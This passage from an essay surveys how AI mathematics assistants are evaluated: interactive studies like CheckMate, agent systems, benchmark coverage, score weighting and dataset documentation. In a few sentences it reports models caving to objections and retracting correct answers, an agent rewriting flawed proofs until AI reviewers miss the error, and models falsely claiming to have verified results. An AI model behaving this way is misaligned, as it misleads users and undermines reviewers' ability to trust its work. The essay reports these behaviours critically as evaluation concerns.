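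A direct test could reuse Lean statements with known defects, such as the 296 unfaithful items in FaithAlign. The model would see only the code and would have to describe it as written, including any mistakes. For the version without `[ContinuousAdd X]`, a faithful text would be "let X be a real or complex vector space with a topology in which scaling is continuous". A text that used "topological vector space" instead would read better but describe a different theorem.

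The text also has to be readable. Given the correct code, a model could accurately list all six bracketed assumptions one by one, but a mathematician would write "let X be a real or complex topological vector space". A grader would need to score accuracy and style separately.

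## Context, dialogue and tools

Almost every test described so far scores one response to one prompt. Mathematicians usually read the response and then ask a follow-up question that depends on it.

Suppose two assistants are asked to prove that the sum A + B of two compact sets is compact. One uses the compactness of A × B, and the user asks why A × B is compact. The other uses nets, and the user asks what a net is. From then on the assistants are answering different questions, so a tester has to compare whole sessions rather than individual turns.

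The type of question can also change during a session. After a curriculum-like request for a proof, the user may ask whether "closed" would do instead of "compact", then ask for a counterexample, and then ask whether anyone has published it, which requires a literature search. An assistant that is good at proofs but invents references would do well for most of this session and mislead the user at the end.

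### One request, three sessions

| Session | What the assistant receives | What the user needs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | "Prove that A + B is compact if A and B are." | A complete proof, at a level the assistant has to guess |
| Prompt with background | The same request and the user's course notes | A proof that uses only what the notes cover, in their notation |
| Dialogue | The same request, then whatever the user asks next | A proof that the user understands by the end |

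Background material narrows what counts as a good response. If the user's notes cover nets but not products of spaces, the proof through A × B is still correct, but it relies on a concept the user hasn't met. More text doesn't always help, though, and GPT-OSS-120B translated definitions into Lean slightly less well when it also received the text before them.

In their practical guide *The Agentic Researcher*, Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) point out that a chatbot starts each session afresh unless the user supplies the context again. They found it especially useful to give an AI agent a write-up of the problem and the approaches already tried. This advice comes from their own projects rather than a comparison, but it would be easy to test by running the same requests with and without the write-up.

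Only a dialogue can test how an assistant responds to objections. If the user objects to a mistake, such as ChatGPT's claim that the full square is not compact, a good assistant withdraws it, but if the user objects to a correct proof, it explains why the proof is right. An assistant that always gives in would get full marks on a test with only justified objections.

### CheckMate

*Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (Collins, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) is the founding study of such sessions. The researchers built a platform called CheckMate and in April 2023 invited volunteers, from undergraduates to professors, to use it for help with proofs. The 54 problems came from ProofWiki, nine from each of six undergraduate topics.

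Each volunteer chose a topic and rated, from 0 to 6, how confident they were of solving the first problem alone. They then asked a model for help, in up to 20 exchanges. Afterwards, they rated every response on two scales. Correctness ran from 1 (completely incorrect) to 6 (completely correct), with 0 for responses with no mathematics. Helpfulness ran from 0 (actively harmful) to 6 (definitely helpful), with 3 for a response unlikely to help or hurt. Volunteers who could already solve the problem had to imagine being an undergraduate seeing it for the first time.

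Volunteers queried InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4 and rated the interactions, using a different problem for each model and not knowing which model was which. They then ranked the three. Collins and colleagues published the resulting 25 entries, which contain 261 rated interactions, as the MathConverse dataset. Volunteers sent each model 3.4 queries on average and never more than 12. They usually preferred GPT-4, and nobody ranked it last.

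Newer models have long since replaced all three, so the ranking does not help anyone choose an assistant now. The method is still useful, especially the separate scales and the published conversations, which other researchers can rate again.

### Correct but unhelpful, wrong but useful

Correctness and helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.83, so a straight-line fit on correctness would account for about 69% (0.83²) of the variation in helpfulness. Some of the correlation may arise because the same person gave both ratings, one right after the other.

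The study needed two scales because correctness and helpfulness sometimes differed. One GPT-4 response got 2 for correctness, meaning several critical errors, but 4 for helpfulness, because it outlined a correct proof and named the theorem needed. Other responses got 6 for correctness and only 3 for helpfulness, often because they were far too long. When one volunteer asked how to find a certain polynomial, GPT-4 replied with four general steps for finding polynomials, starting with "determine the degree".

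In number theory, the three models had similar average correctness scores: 3.2 for InstructGPT, 3.6 for ChatGPT and 3.2 for GPT-4. Their average helpfulness scores were 2.2 for InstructGPT, 3.3 for ChatGPT and 3.5 for GPT-4. GPT-4's flawed answers may have included more useful material, but each average covers only five or six problems, so the difference could be due to chance.

### What the volunteers asked

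Collins and colleagues sorted the queries into ten categories. Over 90% of first queries fell into the first four categories in the table. The last column matches the categories to the six question types.

| Query | Example | Nearest question type |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | What is a Hall subgroup? | Retrieval |
| General question about the topic | When are two planes parallel? | Retrieval |
| The whole problem, pasted in | Help me prove this statement. | Curriculum-like |
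| One step of the problem | First, let's prove a lemma. | Proof completion |
| Clarifying question | Does it hold if p is not prime? | Proof-specific |
| Meaning of something in the response | What is τ here? | Explanation |
| Reason for a step | Why add the whole set at step 2? | Explanation |
| Request for an example | Can you show me one? | Examples |
| Correction | Your polynomial has degree 2 and two roots, so it isn't a counterexample. | None |
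| Correction put as a question | But a contraction isn't a homeomorphism? | None |

The six types do not include corrections because these make sense only after a response. The models handled corrections worst, while definitions were among their most helpful responses. Volunteers with little experience of AI were more likely to paste in the whole problem, and experienced ones more often asked for a definition or a single step.

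The table is a poor guide to what research mathematicians ask. The volunteers had a textbook theorem to prove, so they had little reason to ask for references or test a conjecture. Only one volunteer asked for the intuition behind a proof.

### When they stopped

Volunteers tended to stop after rating a response above 4 on both scales or below 2 on both. A short session can therefore mean either that the assistant solved the problem at once or that it was no help.

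In some sessions, the volunteer kept correcting the model, and the model kept apologizing and repeating the mistake until the volunteer gave up. Ratings generally fell as sessions went on. Volunteers who got a good answer early had already left, so the later ratings came disproportionately from sessions that were going badly, and the decline doesn't necessarily mean that the models got worse.

### Errors that the user cannot see

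Some volunteers who doubted they could solve a problem alone gave full marks for correctness to wrong responses. One such response gave the wrong degree for a polynomial. Another volunteer asked whether there was a better estimate for approximating numbers by fractions, and the model supplied one that the volunteer recognised as false only when rereading the conversation at the end. CheckMate requires volunteers to reread the conversation, but ordinary users may never do so.

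Collins and colleagues suggest that outside experts should rate the conversations too. An expert's rating is a better measure of correctness, and the difference between that rating and the user's measures how misleading the errors were. But experts also make mistakes. Henkel (2025), in *The Mathematician's Assistant*, cites a finding from the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of over 5,000 graded proofs, that human judges were right 90.4% of the time.

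Users can also ask the assistant to check its own work, but this is a weak safeguard. In the same corpus, four models judged their own and one another's proofs, and three were least accurate when judging their own. In one CheckMate case study, GPT-4 apologized for a correct answer merely because the user asked how certain it was.

A user can also keep an error from reaching the assistant. After the study began, Collins and colleagues learned that two of their problems were misstated. One asked for a proof that nˣ + nʸ = nᶻ has solutions only when n = 2, which overlooks n = 0. They left both in to see what would happen. Experienced volunteers often corrected a statement in their heads or typed only the theorem's name, so the model never received the faulty version. A tester who chooses the problem a user sees therefore does not control what the user sends to the assistant.

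### DeepMind's AI co-mathematician

More recent systems are built for projects that last hours or days. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026) describe one from Google DeepMind in *AI co-mathematician*. The user and a coordinating agent first agree on a research question and goals. Other agents then search the literature, run code and write proofs, while AI reviewers check their reports. The user can step in at any time.

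A few mathematicians have used the system for their own research. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that satisfaction varied and that some users found it less effective for their work, but they give no figures. They describe three successes in detail.

Marc Lackenby asked an AI system about an open problem in group theory. The first write-up was a proof that one of the AI reviewers had marked as flawed. Lackenby thought the proof's strategy was very clever and saw how to fill the gap. The system then wrote out a complete proof, which he generalized. A test that scored only the first write-up would have given the system no credit.

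Gergely Bérczi supplied a note with background, known methods and a hint from an earlier AI experiment. The system produced proofs of two of his conjectures, which people were still checking when the paper appeared. It also found that one conjecture was false for n = 1 and n = 2, and proved a corrected version. The third user, Semon Rezchikov, got a lemma he needed. He also valued finding out quickly that one approach didn't work, because he could have spent a week on it. None of the scores in the earlier sections would reflect that benefit.

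To test the system on benchmarks, Zheng and colleagues had to run it without a user. In benchmark mode, it skips the opening conversation, has "solve the problem" as its only goal and must answer within a time limit. It solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) on the old version of FrontierMath's Tier 4, compared with 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is built on. This score doesn't measure how well the system works with a mathematician, and newer models have since passed it.

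The improvement over Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from several things, and tools are clearly one of them. On a tiling problem from DeepMind's internal test, the system turned the central question into a logic puzzle and solved it with existing software, while Gemini alone attempted a much harder theoretical argument. But the system also reviews its work repeatedly and has no limit on the number of model calls. To measure what the tools add, a tester would have to give Gemini the same amount of computation but no tools.

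The repeated reviews can also hide flaws, because an agent that can't repair an argument occasionally keeps rewriting it until the reviewers no longer notice the problem. Users may miss it too, since mathematicians tend to take good typesetting as a sign of rigour. This is another reason not to rely on users' ratings of correctness.

### MathCoPilot and other accounts

*MathCoPilot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that displays a proof as a flowchart. The user chooses a strategy, then clicks on any step to edit it, have it explained, have it proved in Lean, or split it into smaller steps.

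The paper tests only models and leaves trials with users to future work. In the most relevant experiment, the system attempted 12 problems that GPT-5.4 had failed to solve. It produced verified proofs for nine, and for a tenth after splitting up the difficult steps. GPT-5.4 might also have solved some of them on a second attempt, so a fair comparison would give it the same number of further tries. The experiment also doesn't measure how much a mathematician's guidance adds.

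The tenth problem asked for a proof that a certain integral behaves like −0.10e^(3.98x)/x for large x. This is literally false unless the exponent is exactly 3.98, because the effect of any rounding error in the exponent grows with x. MathCoPilot instead proved an exact formula and showed separately that the rounded numbers are close to the true ones. A grader that required a proof of the original statement would reject this answer, even though a mathematician would welcome the change.

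*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) collects several first-hand accounts of research with AI, including one by Jang and Ryu, who used ChatGPT to prove a result about a well-known optimization algorithm. It quotes their estimate that about 80% of ChatGPT's arguments were incorrect. An average over all the responses would have rated those sessions poorly, although they led to a proof, because Jang and Ryu could recognize the arguments that worked. A less expert user might have accepted an incorrect one. *The AI Research Assistant* (2026), an account of another project, reports that models sometimes claimed to have verified results that were wrong, and often kept pursuing unproductive approaches when stuck.

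People are more likely to write up a project that succeeded, so such accounts can't show how often these sessions work. Recruitment causes a similar problem in organized studies. Collins and colleagues found volunteers through their own contacts, a university mailing list and a forum for Lean users. Stump and colleagues report that many of the mathematicians who wrote the Leipzig questions used the chat on the project's platform, but these mathematicians had already chosen to spend time testing AI.

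### Separating the user's work from the assistant's

Lackenby filled the gap in a proof whose strategy came from the system, so the proof can't be credited to either alone. Often users can't tell who contributed what. One early-career mathematician in the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues sometimes found it hard to say whether an idea came from the AI or arose in discussion with it. Another had missed obvious observations because the AI hadn't suggested them, and that kind of loss can't be seen in a log of the conversation.

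*AI Mathematician as a Partner in Advancing Mathematical Discovery* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how people helped an AI system with a problem in homogenization theory, which studies materials with very fine structure. They broke the problem into smaller goals, selected methods and checked intermediate results, and the work ended in a complete proof. Finding out which of these interventions the system needed would require running it again without them.

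A controlled study can measure the joint effect by giving comparable problems to users alone, to the assistant alone and to users with the assistant. Suppose users alone solve 40%, the assistant alone solves 50%, and the two together solve 65%. The collaboration beats either one, but the study should also compare it with the share of problems that at least one side solved alone. If that share is above 65%, the collaboration lost some solutions that one side could find alone, perhaps because the assistant talked users out of good ideas. The study should count these problems directly. Estimating the share by assuming that the successes are independent gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%, which is too high because in practice both sides tend to fail on the same hard problems.

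The study could also collect users' answers before and after the conversation. If 20 of 100 users change from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong, reporting only the net gain of 12 would leave out the 8 whom the assistant misled.

### Studies that outlast their models

A study with human users can take months, and by then the models it tested may be obsolete. The users change as well. In early 2026, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said in Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* that AI had mostly not yet entered the daily lives of working mathematicians. By August, a quarter of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use.

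*From Solvers to Research* recommends evaluating versioned workflows, so that readers know which combination of model, tools and procedure produced a result. Published conversations also help, but privacy can prevent their release. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), a study of students who learned proofs with AI help, used interaction logs, surveys and interviews, and used GPT-5.2 to classify the study sessions. Its logs are not public, so other researchers can't check the classifications.

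Even with the logs, a tester can't replay an old conversation with a new model, because every prompt after the first was a reaction to the old model's responses. One solution is a simulated user, a language model that takes the mathematician's role and talks to each new assistant. It would have to behave like the people it replaces. If it can already prove the theorem, it will notice errors that a real student would accept, and if it has no limit on patience, it will continue after a third repeated mistake, when a real student would give up. As a first check, testers could compare the simulated user's queries and stopping points with those of the volunteers in MathConverse.

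A simpler method is to fix the beginning of the conversation and score only the next response. Wenda Li did something similar by hand in one of the CheckMate case studies. GPT-4 had proved that, for every k > 0, a random variable lies at least k standard deviations from its mean with probability at most 1/k². Li then asked whether the proof still worked for particular values of k, including √2 − 1 and √2 − 2. GPT-4 recognized that it fails for √2 − 2, which is negative. Every new model can be given the same proof and follow-up question, and a program can score the reply.

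## Which datasets cover which question types, and what is missing

Frieder and colleagues built the 2023 dataset GHOSTS to test one assistant on several kinds of mathematical request. Its 709 prompts, which include the exercise about A + B, fall into six parts.

| Part of GHOSTS | Prompts | Task | Nearest question type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Text | 130 | Exercises from textbooks on functional analysis, topology and probability | Curriculum-like |
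| Holes-in-Proofs | 162 | Fill a gap in a proof or finish it | Proof completion |
| Olympiad-Problem-Solving | 101 | Solve problems from a competition training book | Curriculum-like |
| Symbolic-Integration | 100 | Find an integral | Curriculum-like |
| MATH | 138 | Solve problems sampled from the MATH dataset | Curriculum-like |
| Search-Engine-Aspects | 78 | State a definition, name an object or outline the proof of a named theorem | Retrieval |

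The researchers rated the responses themselves, from 1 to 5. A 1 meant the model had misunderstood the question, a 2 meant it had understood but its answer was entirely wrong, and a 5 meant the answer was completely correct. They also gave every response rated 2, 3 or 4 at least one error code. ChatGPT's false counterexample received codes for badly wrong statements, a missing proof step and an inference that doesn't follow.

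Two versions of ChatGPT from January 2023 answered all 709 prompts and 24 reworded ones, and GPT-4 answered a selection of 170, for a total of 1,636 ratings. The older ChatGPT averaged 3.20. It did best at naming an object from a description (4.30) and usually scored above 3.5, the researchers' pass mark, when stating a fact or filling a gap. It did worse on graduate-level proofs, averaged 2.51 on integrals, and got a 2 on three quarters of the olympiad problems. These scores are out of date, since a model has now earned full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

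GPT-4's average of 4.15 isn't directly comparable with ChatGPT's. GPT-4 was tested on 170 prompts, ten from each of the dataset's 17 files, so a file with 15 prompts counted as much as one with 101. The two ChatGPT versions had similar averages, but when one version scored a 4 on a prompt, the other also scored a 4 less than half the time. Some of these differences may be due to chance.

### Does GHOSTS cover the first four types?

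Frieder and colleagues claimed in 2024 that GHOSTS covers the first four question types, from curriculum-like questions to retrieval, but the dataset's list of parts only partly supports this.

Of the 709 prompts, 469 are curriculum-like questions, and the set clearly includes retrieval questions. The second-largest group is proof completion, the fifth type, which the claim leaves out. Proof-completion prompts require a model to supply missing steps but don't test whether it can find an error.

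Some of the textbook exercises require an example or counterexample. One exercise is to prove that the sum of two closed sets may not be closed. ChatGPT chose the intervals [0, 1] and (1, 2], although the second isn't closed, and gave their sum as [0, 2], which is closed. The dataset has no separate score for these exercises, so readers can't tell how well a model finds counterexamples.

Coverage of proof-specific questions is doubtful, because none of the five question-type tags corresponds to them. The nearest match is a prompt containing a chain of inequalities, where the task is to name the known result that justifies one of them (Hölder's inequality). This question is about a proof, but not about whether the proof is effective or elementary, or which other strategies would work.

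GHOSTS therefore covers three types well, though not the ones in the claim, and touches on a fourth. The researchers calculated that covering every combination of their difficulty levels, question tags and kinds of unfamiliar prompt would take 60 parts, too many for one research group.

### Coverage in late 2026

The table lists two or three main datasets for each type, and the entries in each row follow the same order. A single entry applies to all the datasets for that type. "Public" includes items from existing books and papers, because a model may have been trained on the source even if nobody has released the item. The table also includes one dataset not covered in earlier sections, from *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026). It has 341 tasks from 24 advanced sources. In each task, an agent receives a theorem stated in Lean and its proof in ordinary language, and has to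 write the Lean proof, including any definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacks.

| Question type | Main datasets | Level | Grader | Session type | Public or private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum-like | FrontierMath; ArXivMath; IMProofBench | Research | Program; LLM judge; experts and program | Single prompt | Mostly private; public; private |
| Proof-specific | ProofRank; 80 problems with 217 known strategies | Competition | LLM judge; LLMs, with people for disputed cases | Single prompt | Public |
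| Explanations and (counter)examples | TheoremExplainBench; CounterMath | Mixed; university | LLM judges | Single prompt | Public |
| Retrieval | Re²Math; NaturalProofs | Research; university and research | LLM judge; stored references | Prompt with background; single prompt | Public |
| Informal proof completion | Holes-in-Proofs; Hard2Verify | School and university; olympiad | Experts; stored error labels | Single prompt | Public |
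| Formal–informal translation | MathAtlas; AutoformBench | Graduate; advanced | LLM judge; Lean | Single prompt; prompt with background | Public |

The first row could list several times as many datasets. No dataset has been built specifically for the question type in the second row. Only the first row includes private items, so contamination is harder to rule out for the other five types. The table leaves out dialogues because the CheckMate conversations mix several question types.

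Some datasets also mix question types within one item. *FormalProofBench* (2026) gives a model 200 graduate-level problems, each stated in words and in Lean, and requires a Lean proof. Some solutions depend on a theorem that was only recently added to Mathlib, so the model may have to find it first. If the model fails such an item, the score doesn't show whether it failed to find the theorem or to write the proof.

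### Suites that span several types

*GAUSS* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the widest recent suite. It sorts problems by twelve skills instead of by question type, but its sample problems touch all six types except formal translation. They include stating the definition of a random curve, checking a proof, comparing two proofs, explaining to a mathematician why symplectic geometry suits classical mechanics, and finding a set with unusual properties. Some items come with the title of a research paper and a concept from it, so they also test the use of background material.

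One of the proofs to check concludes that every perfect number is even. A number n is perfect if its divisors, including n, add up to 2n. The proof applies Möbius inversion to this equation and gets n as a sum of even terms. Möbius inversion recovers a function from its sums over divisors, but it needs the equation to hold for every divisor of n, and the proof assumes it only for n itself. This is a good test of proof checking, although the item comes from a public website.

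Another item is less successful because it doesn't isolate taste. The model must choose the more elegant of two solutions to an olympiad problem. The first constructs a sequence of 16 numbers but offers only the words "one checks" in place of a proof that 17 is impossible. The second proves this in one line, so a model could prefer it just because it is complete.

Zhang and colleagues report a profile of strengths and weaknesses instead of one score. They rated GPT-5-thinking, a model from 2025, as strong at evaluating arguments and weak at computation and generalization. A profile with twelve entries needs far more items than a single score for the same precision. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their pool of items is small and that proofs and creative work are hard to grade.

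*MathAdv* (2026) is narrower, but it tests the same mathematics through Lean proofs, multiple-choice questions about the relevant knowledge, and direct-answer questions. Of the 321 problems, 298 have a Lean statement. If a model answers the multiple-choice and direct-answer questions correctly but fails in Lean, its difficulty is probably with formal proof. Separate datasets on different topics couldn't show this so clearly. However, all the tasks are close to curriculum questions.

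MathArena, a platform by Dekoninck and colleagues, includes ArXivMath, which has short-answer questions, BrokenArXiv, which has false statements, and ArXivLean, which requires Lean proofs of recent results. It is the most current of these suites, with new editions every month or quarter. Its developers say that tests of interactive work, conveying ideas and making conjectures are missing.

### Why one average misleads

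Suppose assistant X scores 90 on problems and 40 on retrieval, while assistant Y scores 70 on both. The plain averages are 65 for X and 70 for Y, so Y seems better. But if a fraction p of a user's requests are problems, X's average for that user is

90p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 50p.

This equals Y's 70 when p = 0.6. Y is better for anyone who needs retrieval more than 40% of the time, and X is better for anyone who needs it less. A leaderboard with a single score uses one fixed value of p, whatever mix of questions its readers ask.

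MathArena's overall score, for example, averages over all questions in the current editions, using estimates for any that a model hasn't attempted. Benchmarks with more questions therefore count for more. The percentages for the first two benchmarks below are averages of three monthly editions.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArXivMath | 157 | 93% | 83% |
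| BrokenArXiv | 163 | 83% | 77% |
| ArXivLean | 53 | 36% | 47% |
| Average with equal weight for each question | 373 | 80.6% | 75.3% |
| Average with equal weight for each benchmark | | 71% | 69% |

GPT-6.1 Sol leads Opus 5.5 by five points overall, mainly because Lean proofs make up only 14% of the questions. The two models are nearly tied when each benchmark has equal weight. If the other two benchmarks share the remaining weight equally, Opus 5.5 moves ahead once Lean proofs count for more than about 41% of the total weight. That threshold is rough because Opus 5.5 leads by only six problems on ArXivLean.

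Averaging scores across tests also requires a point to mean the same on each. BrokenArXiv awards three points for identifying a statement as false, two for admitting failure, one for proving a different statement without saying so, and none for claiming a proof. An assistant that always replied "I could not prove this" would score 66.7% on BrokenArXiv and zero on the other two benchmarks. Its overall average would be 29%, even though it would be useless. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate an average of only 17.6% for o4-mini, the best model of May 2025, which solved some problems.

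Weights can't express every preference either. A mathematician who can spot a bad proof but not an invented theorem may want a minimum score on retrieval, however well the assistant solves problems. Separate scores for each question type let readers set such a minimum and still combine the scores with their own weights.

### Gaps within the question types

Proof-specific questions have the least coverage. The two datasets in the table measure style and count strategies on competition problems, and neither tests whether a model can tell what a given research proof establishes. The main obstacle is supplying and annotating each proof, rather than grading, since many such questions have short answers. Formal proofs could provide some annotations automatically. A program could delete a hypothesis from a Lean theorem and record which steps then fail, though people would have to match those steps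 to the lines of the ordinary proof.

All the tests of explanations, including *GAUSS*, rely on opinions. *GAUSS* uses a rubric from 0 to 3 for how well an explanation suits its audience. A better dataset would store several explanations of each theorem, along with readers' results on a follow-up problem. Researchers would have to collect these results only once, and could then check LLM judges against them. If a judge preferred the explanations that helped readers most, researchers would have some reason to trust its grades for new ones.

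The lack of a benchmark for informalization also makes it harder to check the training data of translators. Ju and Dong describe how developers produce large training sets by having a model describe theorems from Mathlib in words. A translator then trains on the pairs in reverse, from words to formal statements. If a description leaves out a hypothesis, the translator learns to add that hypothesis when translating texts that don't contain it.

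Re²Math, from Lyu and colleagues, and AutoformBench supply background material and test whether a model can use it. No dataset in the table tests whether a model stays within the supplied material in ordinary mathematical writing. Testers could attach two different sets of course notes to the same request and accept only proofs that fit the notes supplied. Such pairs would take fairly little work to make because the theorem and its reference proofs would stay the same.

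### Workflows

Mathematicians often need several of these abilities in sequence. Frieder and colleagues call such a sequence a workflow and divide workflows roughly into global ones, which occur throughout mathematics, and local ones, which are specific to one field. In 2024 they knew of no dataset that recorded the intermediate stages of a workflow.

Their global example is literature search. A mathematician picks an object that others may have seen before, looks for work that describes it, and judges whether that work is relevant. Suppose a counting problem gives 1, 4 and 44 for the first three cases. The Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences lists these numbers in connection with paths in lattices, but they are also products of Lucas numbers (1, 1 × 4 and 1 × 4 × 11). Three terms aren't enough to tell which connection matters, so the assistant has to compute another term or use the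 context.

A local example is the energy method, which bounds the growth of a solution to a differential equation. Take u′ = u − u³.

1. Choose a quantity to follow, such as E = u².
2. Differentiate it, using the equation: E′ = 2uu′ = 2u² − 2u⁴.
3. Bound the derivative: E′ ≤ 2u² = 2E.
4. Apply Grönwall's lemma, which turns this inequality into E(t) ≤ E(0)e²ᵗ for t ≥ 0.

Frieder and colleagues suggest storing such a workflow as a tuple of the equation, the quantity, its derivative, the bound and the final inequality. A computer algebra system can check the second step for any quantity the model picks. The model's choices are harder to grade. Every step above is correct, but the result allows exponential growth, even though solutions of this equation stay bounded. Keeping the term −2u⁴ would have shown this. A grader who checked only validity would give full marks to a bound that is too weak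 to be useful.

Mathematicians working in knot theory have to decide what to try. To show that two knots are the same, they look for a sequence of permitted moves that turns one diagram into the other. To show that the knots differ, they compute an invariant, a quantity that the moves never change, and get different values. Existing software can check the moves and compute many invariants. But if the values agree, the knots may still differ, and the mathematician has to choose another invariant or go back to looking for moves. In the four-dimensional workflow of Frieder and colleagues, the mathematician first tries to show that two spaces are smoothly equivalent, and computes an invariant to tell them apart only if that fails. A test that records only the final answer doesn't measure whether an assistant changes its approach at a sensible time.

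Longer workflows are much harder to turn into data. For example, one workflow for defining a new invariant using Floer theory, which counts certain curves, has eight steps, from choosing a geometric setting to proving that the result doesn't depend on the choices made. If each step had three options, there would be 3⁸ = 6,561 routes, and a dataset could contain only a few of them.

Scores on separate tasks don't predict success on a workflow that combines them. Suppose a user needs a problem solved and then a reference found, and each assistant succeeds on the two steps independently. If X solves 90% of problems and finds 40% of references, while Y succeeds 70% of the time at each, X completes both steps 36% of the time and Y 49%. Y does better on this workflow even though both assistants average 70% for a user whose requests are 60% problems and 40% reference searches.

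There has been some progress since 2024. AutoformBench requires agents to build definitions, lemmas and proofs that fit together, and Arnal and colleagues found that success depended less on the field than on building the missing pieces. In a more open-ended test, Dekoninck and colleagues gave four AI agents 48 hours and $500 each to choose a topic and write a post for the MathArena blog, and three of the researchers reviewed every post. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra wrote technically strong posts that a general audience couldn't follow. Only Opus wrote a very relevant post with new insights, and that post still needed editing. One post per agent is too few to rank the agents, and the posts were about evaluating models rather than new mathematics. But the exercise tested choosing a question and communicating the result, which no dataset in the table does.

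### Which complaints of 2024 have researchers met?

Frieder and colleagues complained that few datasets went beyond undergraduate mathematics. Researchers have since built more advanced datasets for both problems and proofs, and models now do well on several of them. Proof-specific questions still come mostly from competitions.

Some tests now give more detail than a right-or-wrong score. First Proof scores correctness, exposition and attribution separately, and others use checkpoints or identify the errors in a proof, but headline results are still mostly pass rates.

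Automatic grading can now be trusted for short answers, but not for ordinary proofs, as the judges' errors in QEDBench show. BrokenArXiv avoids much of the grading difficulty because every statement in it is false. Any claimed proof must therefore be wrong, and the judge only has to classify what the model did. The judge agreed with a human on 95 of 100 responses, and the human was wrong in three of the five disagreements.

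*Single prompts.* Little has changed. Even MathArena, which now gives models local software such as Python and SageMath, has no user in its tests.

Monthly editions and private items help limit contamination, but only for tests whose owners keep paying for them. Most of the datasets in the coverage table are fixed and public, so they have neither protection.

*There are too few pairs of formal and informal mathematics.* In 2024 the largest effort that Frieder and colleagues cited had 57,000 pairs, which they compared with the much larger amount of informal mathematics that models train on. LoCoBench, from Jana and colleagues, has 58,900 theorems with proofs, about two thirds of them from Mizar. Whole proofs contain more than the statements in the earlier pairs, but the dataset is still tiny next to the informal training data.

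Proof assistants can automate many routine steps, so a model may score well through skill with tools, by breaking a proof into pieces that the software can finish. Frieder and colleagues recommended small test sets built without this automation. The problem remains, since Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 may lead on ArXivLean because it is better at coding. Frieder and colleagues also recommended testing on mathematics that nobody has formalized before. There has been more progress on this, because AutoformBench requires agents to build the theory that Mathlib lacks.

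### A datasheet for mathematical datasets

A datasheet is a list of standard questions that a dataset's makers answer when they publish it, such as who created it and how they collected the data. GHOSTS came with a general datasheet. In 2024, Frieder and colleagues proposed extra questions for mathematics. The table applies some of them to GHOSTS, using information its makers published in 2023.

| Question | Answer for GHOSTS |
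|---|---|
| Does it contain only end results, or intermediate stages too? | Mostly end results, with partial proofs in one part |
| Are the proofs motivated, and who confirmed this? | Not recorded |
| What is the level of difficulty? | From elementary arithmetic to graduate exercises and olympiad problems |
| Who rated the difficulty, and on what scale? | The researchers, in four categories |
| Which subject codes apply? | 78 codes, most often real functions |
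| Who checked correctness, and how? | Researchers with at least a master's degree in mathematics; a second person reviewed fewer than ten random ratings from each part |

Datasets with formal mathematics should also state the name and exact version of the proof assistant and its library. A theorem missing from Mathlib in March may be there in September, so an item that required a long proof may then take one line. Datasets with informal proofs should state the expected level of detail, from a sketch to a proof ready for formalization, so that graders can decide whether an omitted step is a gap.

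The questionnaire has no explicit entry for question type or session type, although the same paper introduced both. It also has none for how often the grader or the reference answers are wrong. Even with a list of everyone who checked FrontierMath's problems, a reader wouldn't have known that 42% of the set would later need correction or removal. It would help to add entries for the error rate found by an independent check of a random sample and the date of that check.
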